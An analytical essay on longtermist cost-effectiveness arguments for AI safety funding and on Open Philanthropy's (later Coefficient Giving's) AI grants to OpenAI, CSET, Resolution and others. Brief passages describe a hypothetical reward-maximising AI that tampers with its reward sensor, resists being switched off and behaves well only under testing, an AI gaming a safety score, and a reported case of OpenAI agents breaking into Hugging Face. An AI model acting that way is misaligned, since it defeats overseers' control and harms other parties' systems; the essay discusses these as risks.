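If the worked example assumes ten billion lives a century and a 20% risk in every century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives. Spending $1 billion to lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points then saves 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 lives per $100. That is down from 100 but still twice the figure for bednets, though the inputs are too uncertain for a factor of two to mean much.

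Thorstad tested whether more optimistic assumptions would restore the large numbers. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century if the risk stays at 20% per century, and 50 centuries if it stays at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the project is worth 4.5 and 49,950 centuries. Growth therefore helps mainly for people who already think the risk is low. Thorstad also considered cutting the risk by a tenth in all future centuries at once, which would gain only five-ninths of a century at a starting risk of 20%.

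### What AI would have to do to end the danger

Longtermists can answer that the risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when it has dangerous technology but has not yet learned to control it. If humanity survives until the danger passes, it could have a very long future.

Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, after which the risk falls to a much lower level and the remaining future is worth S. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

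fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The left-hand term is the value gained during the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed v. Any very large gain must come from the right-hand term, which multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century (fr) by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. This table from *High risk, low reward* gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

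| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

So the reply works only if a short period of danger is followed by very low risk. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on safety, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

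Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but he found little detail about how this would reduce the risk by so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objected that danger in the model comes from consumption, while longtermists mostly worry about technology. He added that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a device that steers asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

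Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) limits its criticism to arguments that do not appeal to AI, and his later paper sets the AI argument aside in a footnote as too large to treat there. The AI argument is the reply to his criticism that matters most here. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, presents the transition to superintelligence as a one-time danger that humanity either survives or does not. If it survives, a benign superintelligence without rivals might permanently suppress the other existential risks.

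For this to produce the large numbers in the table, several things must be true:

- Developers build superintelligence within a century or two.
- The danger from AI mostly ends after the first transition, although developers could go on building new systems that each bring a new risk.
- The surviving system is able and willing to prevent engineered pandemics, major wars and dangerous rivals.
- It keeps doing so for tens of thousands of years or longer.
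- Safety work done today makes this outcome more likely.

These are strong claims about a system whose behaviour nobody can yet predict. The permanence could also be disastrous. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who hands power to an AI that preserves his ideology indefinitely. A world stable enough to avoid extinction for a million years may also be stable enough to keep a terrible government that long. Still, the reply holds if these claims are likely enough to affect the calculation.

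### Is a 1% chance enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has argued that a model with very high stakes can dominate a decision even if it probably isn't true. Suppose someone is 99% confident in constant risk, which makes a 10% cut worth 0.1 centuries, and gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table, where the cut is worth 160. The expected value is about 1.7 centuries, nearly all of it from the unlikely case.

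Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks claims such as the time of perils are implausible to begin with and that their defenders have not given enough evidence for them. In his view, assigning such a claim a probability of 1% does not provide that evidence, and he wants an extensive argument before anyone treats the claim as a serious possibility.

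Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said that his figures illustrated how expected value works, and that he was objecting that Thorstad had called the case for the time of perils inconclusive as though that were enough to dismiss it. He also denied that a sceptic's starting probabilities should be the default.

Chappell is right that a donor can't ignore a hypothesis just because it is unlikely. But 1% is not a modest starting point for an elaborate story about the far future, because at most 100 incompatible stories can each have that probability. If the story requires four independent conditions and each has a 30% chance, its probability is 0.8%. If each has a 3% chance, the probability is below one in a million, and the most favourable case in the table adds almost nothing. Nobody has evidence to settle which estimate is closer to the truth, so the 1% needs as much defence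 as the rest of the argument.

### Cluelessness

The calculations so far have assumed that safety spending does more good than harm. But we may be clueless about this, meaning that we have no adequate grounds to say whether its total long-run effects are good or bad. James Lenman gave the problem of cluelessness its best-known form in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a woman out of pity, which eventually leads to the birth of Adolf Hitler. Almost any action could change who is born centuries later, so its unforeseeable effects may be far larger than its intended ones.

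Hilary Greaves answered part of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). The bandit has no more reason to think that sparing the woman will lead to a future tyrant than that killing her will, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation and he can act on what he can foresee. Cases are harder when people have evidence on both sides and cannot weigh it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example from AI safety. It made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful as products, which probably drew more money into the race to build stronger ones. It isn't obvious how to compare these effects, and they do not cancel out by symmetry.

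Some philosophers think that a person in this position should not have a single precise probability. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an account of an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga, uses the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A range such as 10% to 80% may seem more honest than any one number as an estimate of the chance that the next object will be toothpaste.

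Andreas Mogensen showed how damaging this could be in *Maximal Cluelessness*. Suppose a choice is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every reasonable set of probabilities. If the long-run effects are hard enough to predict, a donor can no longer say that funding malaria prevention is better than granting wishes to sick children. The same reasoning would undermine the claim that funding AI safety is better than either.

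Elga objects that probability ranges permit foolish choices. Suppose one bet loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and another has the results reversed. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But if a person puts the event's probability between 10% and 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so someone who considers them one at a time may refuse both. This is a good reason to be careful with ranges, but it doesn't help a donor choose a precise probability.

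Greaves and MacAskill reply more directly that it is too pessimistic to say AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities would put its value as low as 0.001 lives per $100, though they admit this is less clear when people use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. Their reply is plausible for some projects, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, but it is a judgment and will not persuade anyone who thinks safety research may speed up AI development.

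The problem gets worse if the most important considerations have not occurred to anyone. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages who supports the spread of Christianity, perhaps by force, because nobody has yet thought of the scientific revolution. They would add a catch-all category for everything the planner has not considered. Anthony DiGiovanni has recently argued that this does not help much, because people have no good basis for estimating the value of outcomes they cannot describe. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* suggests giving more weight to the better-supported probability estimates within a range. A commenter replied that the available information may not support any such ranking.

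None of these replies fully answers the objection. The objection is strongest against confident totals that extend to the end of the galaxy. It is weaker against work whose main benefit should appear within decades, because people can observe some of the results and change course.

### Influence that fades

Christian Tarsney modelled a related worry in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. In his model, an action puts the world into a better state, but each year there is a small chance q that some unrelated event will wipe out the difference. The chance that the difference survives for t years is about e^(−qt).

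If the better state is equally valuable every year, the expected benefit is proportional to 1/q. When q, the yearly chance, is one in a thousand, the action is worth about 1,000 years of the difference it makes. If humanity spreads through space and the number of lives grows with the cube of time, the benefit is proportional to 1/q⁴, so dividing q by ten multiplies the benefit by 10,000. Tarsney found that the longtermist case looks strong for people who simply maximise expected value, but that much of this strength may come from small probabilities of astronomical results.

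The best reply is that some states are unusually stable. Extinction is permanent, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that a superintelligence in control of the world could also preserve its goals for as long as civilisation lasts. But survival is less permanent, since people who survive this century can still die out in the next. The reply therefore depends on the answer to Thorstad's question about later risks.

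### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Greaves and MacAskill ask readers to choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, 1,000 times as many as the certain option. Yet it will almost certainly save nobody, and many people think choosing it would be fanatical. Yudkowsky rejected this kind of reasoning as an argument for supporting his own institute.

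Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed why fanaticism is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. The trade looks excellent, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for an unimaginably long life, but its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

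To avoid this result without giving up consistent rankings, a person must refuse some trade in the series, even if the devil offers an arbitrarily larger prize for an arbitrarily small loss of probability. That seems far too timid. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that people who reject fanaticism also face strange consequences, such as letting a choice depend on distant lives it cannot affect.

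Others prefer to ignore very small probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* examines this rule, which treats sufficiently unlikely outcomes as impossible and maximises expected value over the rest. The result depends heavily on the threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested one in two quadrillion. In the worked example, $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion, which is still 2,000 times Monton's threshold.

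A stricter limit also creates a problem. A donor might reasonably ignore the effect of a $10,000 donation, which lowers the risk by one in ten billion. But 100,000 such donations add up to the full $1 billion, which lowers the risk by one in 100,000. If every donor treats their own effect as zero, nobody pays for a programme that all of them might want a government to fund. People already act on probabilities smaller than one in 100,000 when they wear a helmet or a seat belt to avoid a one in a million chance of death.

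For this reason, the objection is fairly weak against a large programme when the 10¹⁴ estimate is used. It is stronger against the 10²⁴ estimate, because much of that figure comes from unlikely futures in which humanity settles space. Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

### The case that counts only people alive now

All these objections concern the far future, so a donor who counts only the eight billion people alive today can avoid most of them. Whether saving present lives justifies the spending depends on the size of the risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and $1 billion prevents one case in a hundred. That saves 80,000 present lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.00001), at $12,500 each. Bednets save a life for about a third of that. But if the chance of catastrophe is 5% and the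 money still prevents one case in a hundred, the cost falls to $250 a life. The spending matches bednets at a risk of roughly 0.3%.

*Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, a discussion on the EA Forum, quotes a calculation that anyone who can lower existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion saves lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. The cautious inputs imply a cost of $1 trillion per percentage point, well above that threshold. A donor who accepts only those inputs therefore has to count the lives of future people to justify the spending, but a donor who thinks the risk is a few per cent does not.

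This is probably the best reply to Thorstad, because it makes no assumption about how long humanity will last after this century. But the donor must still believe that the money reduces the risk, and one contributor to the same discussion questioned whether efforts other than field-building had done more good than harm.

Counting future people can also lead to different policies. *Astronomical Waste* argues that a delay of some decades is trivial compared with even a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Someone who counts only people alive today would have to weigh that reduction against the patients who might die during the delay, waiting for treatments that advanced AI could have helped to find.

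## Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a priority

Open Philanthropy began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and gave away money on behalf of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016 it made the risks of advanced AI a major priority, although its staff could not say when transformative AI would arrive, what form it would take or how dangerous it would be. Only four years earlier, Karnofsky, who led the foundation, had published the best-known case against funding the Singularity Institute.

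Karnofsky explained the decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The foundation planned to commit more to AI that year than to any of its other causes, though mostly in senior staff time. He saw few projects ready for a grant and expected to spend the year laying groundwork.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first came across the argument about AI risk in 2007. He wondered why hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried, and guessed that the experts had good reasons they hadn't bothered to explain. The difference between tools and agents looked like one of those reasons.

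Holden Karnofsky described what changed his mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He got to know AI researchers, saw how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, since the subject mixed technical and social questions and did not match any near-term problem in computer science. He also concluded that experts had been silent because few of them had looked into the subject.

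The lack of expert concern, which had counted against the cause, therefore now suggested that it was neglected. But experts may also ignore an idea because it is bad, so a funder needs some way to tell which explanation is right. Foundation staff asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke to 25, about three-quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive but had spent little time on the subject. However, a few prominent people whom the staff thought likely to be very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards agreement. The conversations are stronger evidence for Karnofsky's claim that few experts had studied the risk than for the claim that the risk is large.

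Karnofsky had also distrusted projects in which nobody can try something, measure the result and adjust. Reading about the history of philanthropy made him more hopeful about projects that rest mainly on reasoning. He wrote that his move from sceptic to advocate was a major factor in the foundation's decision. He thought this was appropriate because the foundation had deliberately given individual leaders a lot of influence.

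### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy compared causes on three criteria: importance, or how much is at stake; neglectedness, or how little others are doing; and tractability, or how much progress additional work could make. Effective altruists sometimes write the comparison as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

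The middle units cancel. Small fields attract these donors because of the last factor. Another $1 million doubles the resources of a field that has $1 million but adds only 0.1% to those of a field that has $1 billion. Karnofsky argued for each criterion in words rather than putting numbers through a formula like this.

In assessing AI's importance, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He held this figure with "moderate robustness" and was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. These estimates were judgments, and his colleagues Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith later wrote long reports to give such estimates a firmer basis. Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, but worried that tyrants or terrorists might misuse it, or that a powerful system might pursue a badly specified goal.

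Karnofsky's example of an accident was a system trained to maximise a reward signal, as a game-playing program maximises its score. If the system had enough access to the real world, it could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and then preventing anyone from switching it off. It might pass every test beforehand, because it could use this strategy only once it was more capable and outside the laboratory. Karnofsky did not think a global catastrophe of this kind was very likely, but he thought the stakes could still make it very important. He gave unemployment a lower priority because it would probably develop gradually and was less neglected.

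Open Philanthropy saw these risks as neglected because only a handful of organisations worked on them. Most had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, and Open Philanthropy had helped fund the same round in 2015, but Musk had since shifted his focus to OpenAI. Karnofsky admitted that the AI laboratories might eventually do all the necessary work themselves, which would make the foundation's grants redundant.

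Tractability had been his biggest doubt, since AI might change so much that early research became useless. He now gave this doubt less weight. If transformative AI came within 20 years, the scenario that most needed early work, current methods might still be in use. He had also heard about problems that researchers could start on immediately, such as making a system recognise when its inputs differ greatly from its training data. Even if all the early research proved useless, it would train people who could work on the right problems later.

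That last argument was the foundation's main answer to uncertainty about how advanced AI would be developed. Researchers can switch topics more easily than they can adapt a mathematical theory to a new kind of machine. But the argument makes the tractability test rather easy to pass, since money can attract researchers to almost any subject. It also holds only if they learn something that transfers to other kinds of AI and don't use their skills to speed up AI development.

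Karnofsky also thought it would be easy to do harm. Publicity about AI risk might lead to exaggerated news stories, then to premature regulation, and then to hostility from researchers who opposed the regulation. He worried that his closest advisers and the EA community formed an "echo chamber". He went ahead because he thought a large philanthropist should be willing to take big risks.

### A portfolio in which most grants fail

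Open Philanthropy's general defence of such risks is hits-based giving, an approach it set out in 2016. It was willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. It considered two $1 million grants equally good if one would certainly prevent 500 deaths and the other had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. At an event the following year, Karnofsky described ten big bets of which nine fail "miserably and even comically" and one succeeds well enough to make up for the rest (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

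The table below uses invented numbers to extend the idea to 20 grants of $1 million each. A hit prevents 10,000 deaths and a failure prevents none. Spending the same $20 million on the safe option would prevent 10,000 deaths for certain.

| Chance that each grant is a hit | Expected deaths prevented | Compared with the safe option | Chance that all 20 grants fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40,000 | 4 times as good | 1% |
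| 10% | 20,000 | Twice as good | 12% |
| 5% | 10,000 | Equal | 36% |
| 1% | 2,000 | One-fifth as good | 82% |
| 0.1% | 200 | One-fiftieth as good | 98% |

The portfolio's value is proportional to the chance of a hit, which is the number the funder knows least about. A foundation that estimates this chance at 10% when it is really 2% will think its portfolio is twice as good as the safe option when it is less than half as good. The possibility of harm reduces the margin further. If each grant has a 5% chance of preventing 10,000 deaths and a 2% chance of causing as many, the portfolio's expected net total of deaths prevented falls from 10,000 to 6,000.

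The last column also assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently, and AI safety grants probably don't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that early safety work can matter at all, and that each grant then has a 50% chance of being a hit. Each grant still has a 5% chance of success overall, so the expected total is unchanged, but the chance that all 20 grants fail rises from 36% to 90%. A donor who cares only about expected value can accept this. But it weakens the comparison with venture capital, because making more grants of the same type gives little protection against a mistake they all share.

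Karnofsky supported the approach with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that successes are easier to remember than failures, but he thought these donors came from a fairly small group of prominent philanthropists. The examples show that such successes happen, but estimating how often would require a count of comparable failures.

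The approach also allowed the foundation to make grants without strong evidence, agreement among experts or a case that would convince outsiders. The foundation wanted few people involved in each decision, because compromise tends to produce reasonable grants rather than extraordinary ones. Karnofsky expected the foundation to look overconfident and underinformed, and accepted that it sometimes would be.

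### Can anyone tell whether it works?

This makes hits-based giving hard to falsify. If 20 grants all fail, the funder can say that this was quite likely and that the next one may succeed. In December 2016, Wildeford offered $1,500 in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* to anyone who would study the actual hit rate.

The funder's best answer is to make forecasts, because their accuracy can be measured. If its staff give 100 grants a 10% chance of meeting some goal, about ten should meet it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, grant investigators now forecast the odds of success and track the results. The funder also declines projects if it can't tell what success would look like. Its staff suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. They see this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases, which is a more cautious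 position than the 2016 essay took.

But forecasts work best for events that happen soon, such as a laboratory publishing its results. Predicting such events accurately would not show that a grant had made a catastrophe less likely.

Coefficient Giving names some of its successes and failures, and none of them is an AI safety grant. The successes include early support for David Baker's protein design laboratory, whose work later earned him a Nobel Prize, and campaigns that won cage-free commitments from more than 2,700 companies. The failures include pandemic preparedness advocacy that mostly did not secure the proposed funding, while research on gene drives against malaria has advanced but not yet saved lives.

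In his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger counted the AI safety field as one of the funder's biggest achievements. His best example is MATS, a training programme that was a student side project when it received its first $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. This is good evidence that early money can build a field, but it doesn't show whether the field has reduced the risk from AI. There seems to be no independent published evaluation of the AI grants that addresses this question.

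### Dividing the money between worldviews

Open Philanthropy did not spend everything on reducing existential risk, though a funder who maximises expected value perhaps should if the calculations in favour of it are right. Karnofsky explained this decision in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), using "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving.

His clearest example compares helping people with helping chickens. GiveWell estimated that its top charity saved a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages spared 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years (200 × 2 × 0.25), and $100 buys 10,000. Further research on costs won't settle which is the better use of money, because that depends on how much hens matter morally. Someone who values a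 year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a human's should think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as the charity, while someone who thinks hens have no moral importance should think the campaigns worthless.

Karnofsky favored dividing the money because he expected diminishing returns. He guessed that, beyond a certain point, giving a cause ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. Spending one unit of money on each gives 9 + 5 = 14 units of good, while spending all ten units on the best one gives only 2 × 5 = 10.

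Whether to divide the money depends on how much better the best worldview is. If it is k times as good as each of the others, dividing the money gives 9 + k and concentrating it gives 2k, so concentrating is better once k exceeds 9. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate made AI safety 4,000 times as good as bednets, and on that figure dividing the money would be a serious mistake.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his calculation fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. He did not trust estimates that produced such gaps, because they depended on poorly grounded numbers and on a method that might be wrong. He preferred to treat the plausible worldviews as being in the same range, which let the foundation fund AI safety without accepting astronomical estimates of its value. Critics can fairly say that this avoided the argument, but it also limited how much money a mistake in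 that argument could misdirect.

He also imagined people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with a fortune will put some of it into the others' causes. Under his rule about diminishing returns, the rich person would give up half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while the others would gain much more. The more practical reason was flexibility, since a foundation with experienced staff in several fields can expand one of them quickly if its opinions change, which is roughly what happened with AI.

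### How the AI grants grew

The early record is uneven, because a few large grants dominated it and the foundation counted multi-year grants in the year of the award.

| Year | AI grants |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Part of the Future of Life Institute's research round |
| 2016 | $500,000 to MIRI |
| 2017 | $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI |
| 2019 | $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $2.65 million to MIRI and $250,000 to the future MATS |
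| 2020 | $7.7 million to MIRI |
| 2024 | $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million on the same basis |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected on the same basis |

The first five rows list selected grants, and the last three are totals. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, repeating an estimate from the forum LessWrong, puts all AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, or about 12% of the foundation's giving. By that estimate, OpenAI and the Georgetown centre together received a quarter of the money. But the funder's own total for 2024 is half as large as the estimate for all eight years, which probably uses narrower categories or omits late grants. This makes growth between 2016 and 2024 hard to measure.

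Giving doubled in 2025 and should almost triple in 2026. The technical safety team's funding rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. According to Coefficient Giving, better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, and the field now lacked people and money more than useful research ideas. Grants also became larger. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that it had made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million since the start of that year.

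In 2016 Karnofsky expected that tens of millions of dollars a year would cover the best opportunities in a cause like AI for about a decade. If his rule about diminishing returns still applied, starting from $50 million, a $1 billion budget would do only about two and a half times as much good with 20 times the money. The current budget makes sense only if there are now many more good projects. That is plausible because the field has more researchers and some experiments need expensive computing, but the size of the risk alone does not show it.

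### OpenAI, 2017

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years at $10 million a year, was eight times MIRI's grant of the same year. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and another director were to oversee safety and governance. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that mostly did research to advance AI. It had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader partnership instead.

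Open Philanthropy (2017) expected its partnership with OpenAI to matter more than the money. It thought that organisations able to build transformative AI would strongly affect whether safety research was respected and applied, and it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best examples. If transformative AI came early, OpenAI might have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety. Since it was hard to plan ten years ahead, Open Philanthropy also thought that a close relationship with a leading developer would help it respond to many different situations. By contrast, it had supported MIRI partly to get more approaches into the field.

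Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and wrote that its view of OpenAI as one of the two leading candidates relied heavily on its technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano.

Karnofsky had defended such ties in general the year before. He argued that excluding friends would exclude some of the people whose judgment he valued most. He also argued that the foundation could limit the danger by telling decision-makers about the relationships and seeking advice from people who didn't have them. This approach may be reasonable in a tiny field. But in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI announcement, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with grantees, which made it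 harder for outsiders to judge whether the precautions worked.

Critics argue that the grant sped up the AI development it was supposed to make safer. It gave OpenAI money and a respected supporter from the safety community. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 intensified competition among AI companies.

Defenders reply that OpenAI would have survived without the grant. It had wealthy founders and would probably have looked for investors sooner, so the grant may have delayed its turn towards profit. But research on new models is hard to predict, and extra money pays for extra attempts. The $30 million was also not trivial for OpenAI at the time. Pirate Wires (2026) described a $160 million grant as about four times what Musk gave the original nonprofit, which implies that he gave about $40 million.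 Still, so many investors wanted to fund AI in the following years that the grant probably changed the pace of AI development only slightly.

The benefits are just as hard to establish. Karnofsky could press for safety research and policy work in board meetings, but board discussions are confidential. He left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. He joined Anthropic in 2025, according to the biographical entry *Holden Karnofsky*. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode suggests that board seats gave safety advocates less control than they had hoped, at least once employees and investors had a lot to lose.

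Open Philanthropy had planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk. Those were the right tests, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published detailed answers. From what is known, the grant looks like a reasonable attempt to gain influence that lasted only a few years. Claims that it did serious harm or much good remain unproven.

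### Georgetown's security centre, 2019

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET, which is based in Washington, studies how new technologies affect national security, and AI was its first main subject. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

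Karnofsky had wanted something like this in 2016. He thought regulating AI then would probably do more harm than good, and that public interest had already made hasty regulation a real danger. He hoped to support institutions that could say credibly whether and when governments should act, even if their answer for the foreseeable future was no. He also wanted policy experts to prepare for several scenarios and work with AI researchers to identify signs that one scenario was becoming more likely.

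This kind of work depends less than MIRI's mathematics on how AGI is developed. An official who understands computer chips and military procurement may be useful whether AGI comes from language models or from something else. But a centre devoted to national security may encourage governments to treat AI as a contest with rivals, which could push them to build it faster. The centre's effect on government decisions is also very difficult to isolate, although its reports and staff are easy to count.

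### Resolution, 2026

Resolution, first called Sequent, is a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Its founders came from the alignment team of the British government's AI Security Institute and from the research group Timaeus, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, an entry on a job site. In July 2026, Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. The two organizations confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

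Only $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The unconditional part includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers and for shared services that the field uses.

The largest grant went to Resolution, which has a strong interest in theory. This may seem surprising given what happened to MIRI's programme, but Resolution argues that the situation has changed because leading AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems. It wants these systems to do much of the work, alongside human researchers and small experiments.

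It favours theory because researchers have more ways to check the results. An AI system trying to raise a safety score may find a trick that improves the score without making anything safer. A mathematical proof is harder to fake because each step must follow logically from what came before. This is an advantage if machines are going to produce research faster than people can read it.

However, a proof establishes only what its definitions and assumptions allow. A system could correctly prove a theorem about honest behaviour using a definition of honesty that misses some form of deception. Karnofsky had used an example from cryptography to make the same objection to the Singularity Institute. Resolution's plan to combine theory with experiments may catch some of these errors. Resolution is also less committed to one idea than MIRI was. It wants several research areas that inform one another,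 and it would count evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result.

Resolution's grant is roughly eleven times as large as MIRI's four grants from Open Philanthropy combined. The difference reflects a larger budget, a founder with a strong record and the belief that superintelligence may be only a few years away. The larger grant also means a mistake would cost much more.

### A new name and a call for founders

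Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to show that it now worked with many donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. That was more than twice the previous year's amount, and up to a fifth of its total giving. The team that works with outside donors grew from two people to ten.

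Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains that donors can now support one fund, such as the AI fund, without contributing to the others, and that staff advise donors who want help dividing their money among the funds. A donor convinced by the case for AI safety no longer has to accept the foundation's compromise between worldviews.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a search for people who might start ambitious AI safety organisations. It invites them to work on what it calls "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". It especially hopes to attract employees of leading AI companies, many of whom it thinks could achieve more with their own projects.

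Berger had explained the reasoning in March. Finding a founder and helping to set up an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant, but the new organisation can later use much larger sums. He also warned against funders thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. Project Tailwind increases that risk, because a funder that looks for founders to fill gaps must first decide what the gaps are.

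Decisions have become faster as well. In 2016 every grant needed approval from both Tuna and Karnofsky. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Speed is valuable if little time remains, but it leaves less room to search for counterarguments, a practice Karnofsky had once offered as protection against the echo chamber.

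### One funder and a whole field

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the donations expected in 2026, so it can influence the field even when it isn't trying to. Researchers who know its preferences have a reason to propose work that fits them. If its staff misjudge a research area, that area may get almost no money, and nobody will see the results it could have produced. Hits-based giving makes this worse in one respect, because it deliberately leaves decisions to a few people with unusual opinions. It works better when many funders do it, because one may support an area that another overlooks.

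The funder also pays people who check the AI industry. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* discusses Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. The $36 million appears to be one year of Redwood's two-year grant of more than $70 million. Moskovitz and Tuna have a stake in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Redwood's independence would be easier to trust if its money came from several unrelated donors, though this stake does not show that anyone influenced its findings.

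The main reply is that the field would otherwise have been much smaller. In 2016 there were hardly any other large donors for Open Philanthropy to push aside. It has also supported groups that disagree with one another, and Berger argues that funding whatever is cost-effective leaves grantees free to follow their own plans. This reply is convincing for the early years, but less so now that Open Philanthropy starts organisations itself and can afford to be the only funder of a very large one.

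In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was often reluctant to provide too much of an organisation's budget, and it counted OpenAI's other income as a point in favour of funding it. Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder, though Resolution wants to raise money elsewhere once it has results. Smaller groups already have more choice of funders. The safety research organisation FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund beside Coefficient Giving among its main supporters. A group of that size might survive if Coefficient Giving turned it down, but one that needs $160 million would have few other funders to ask.

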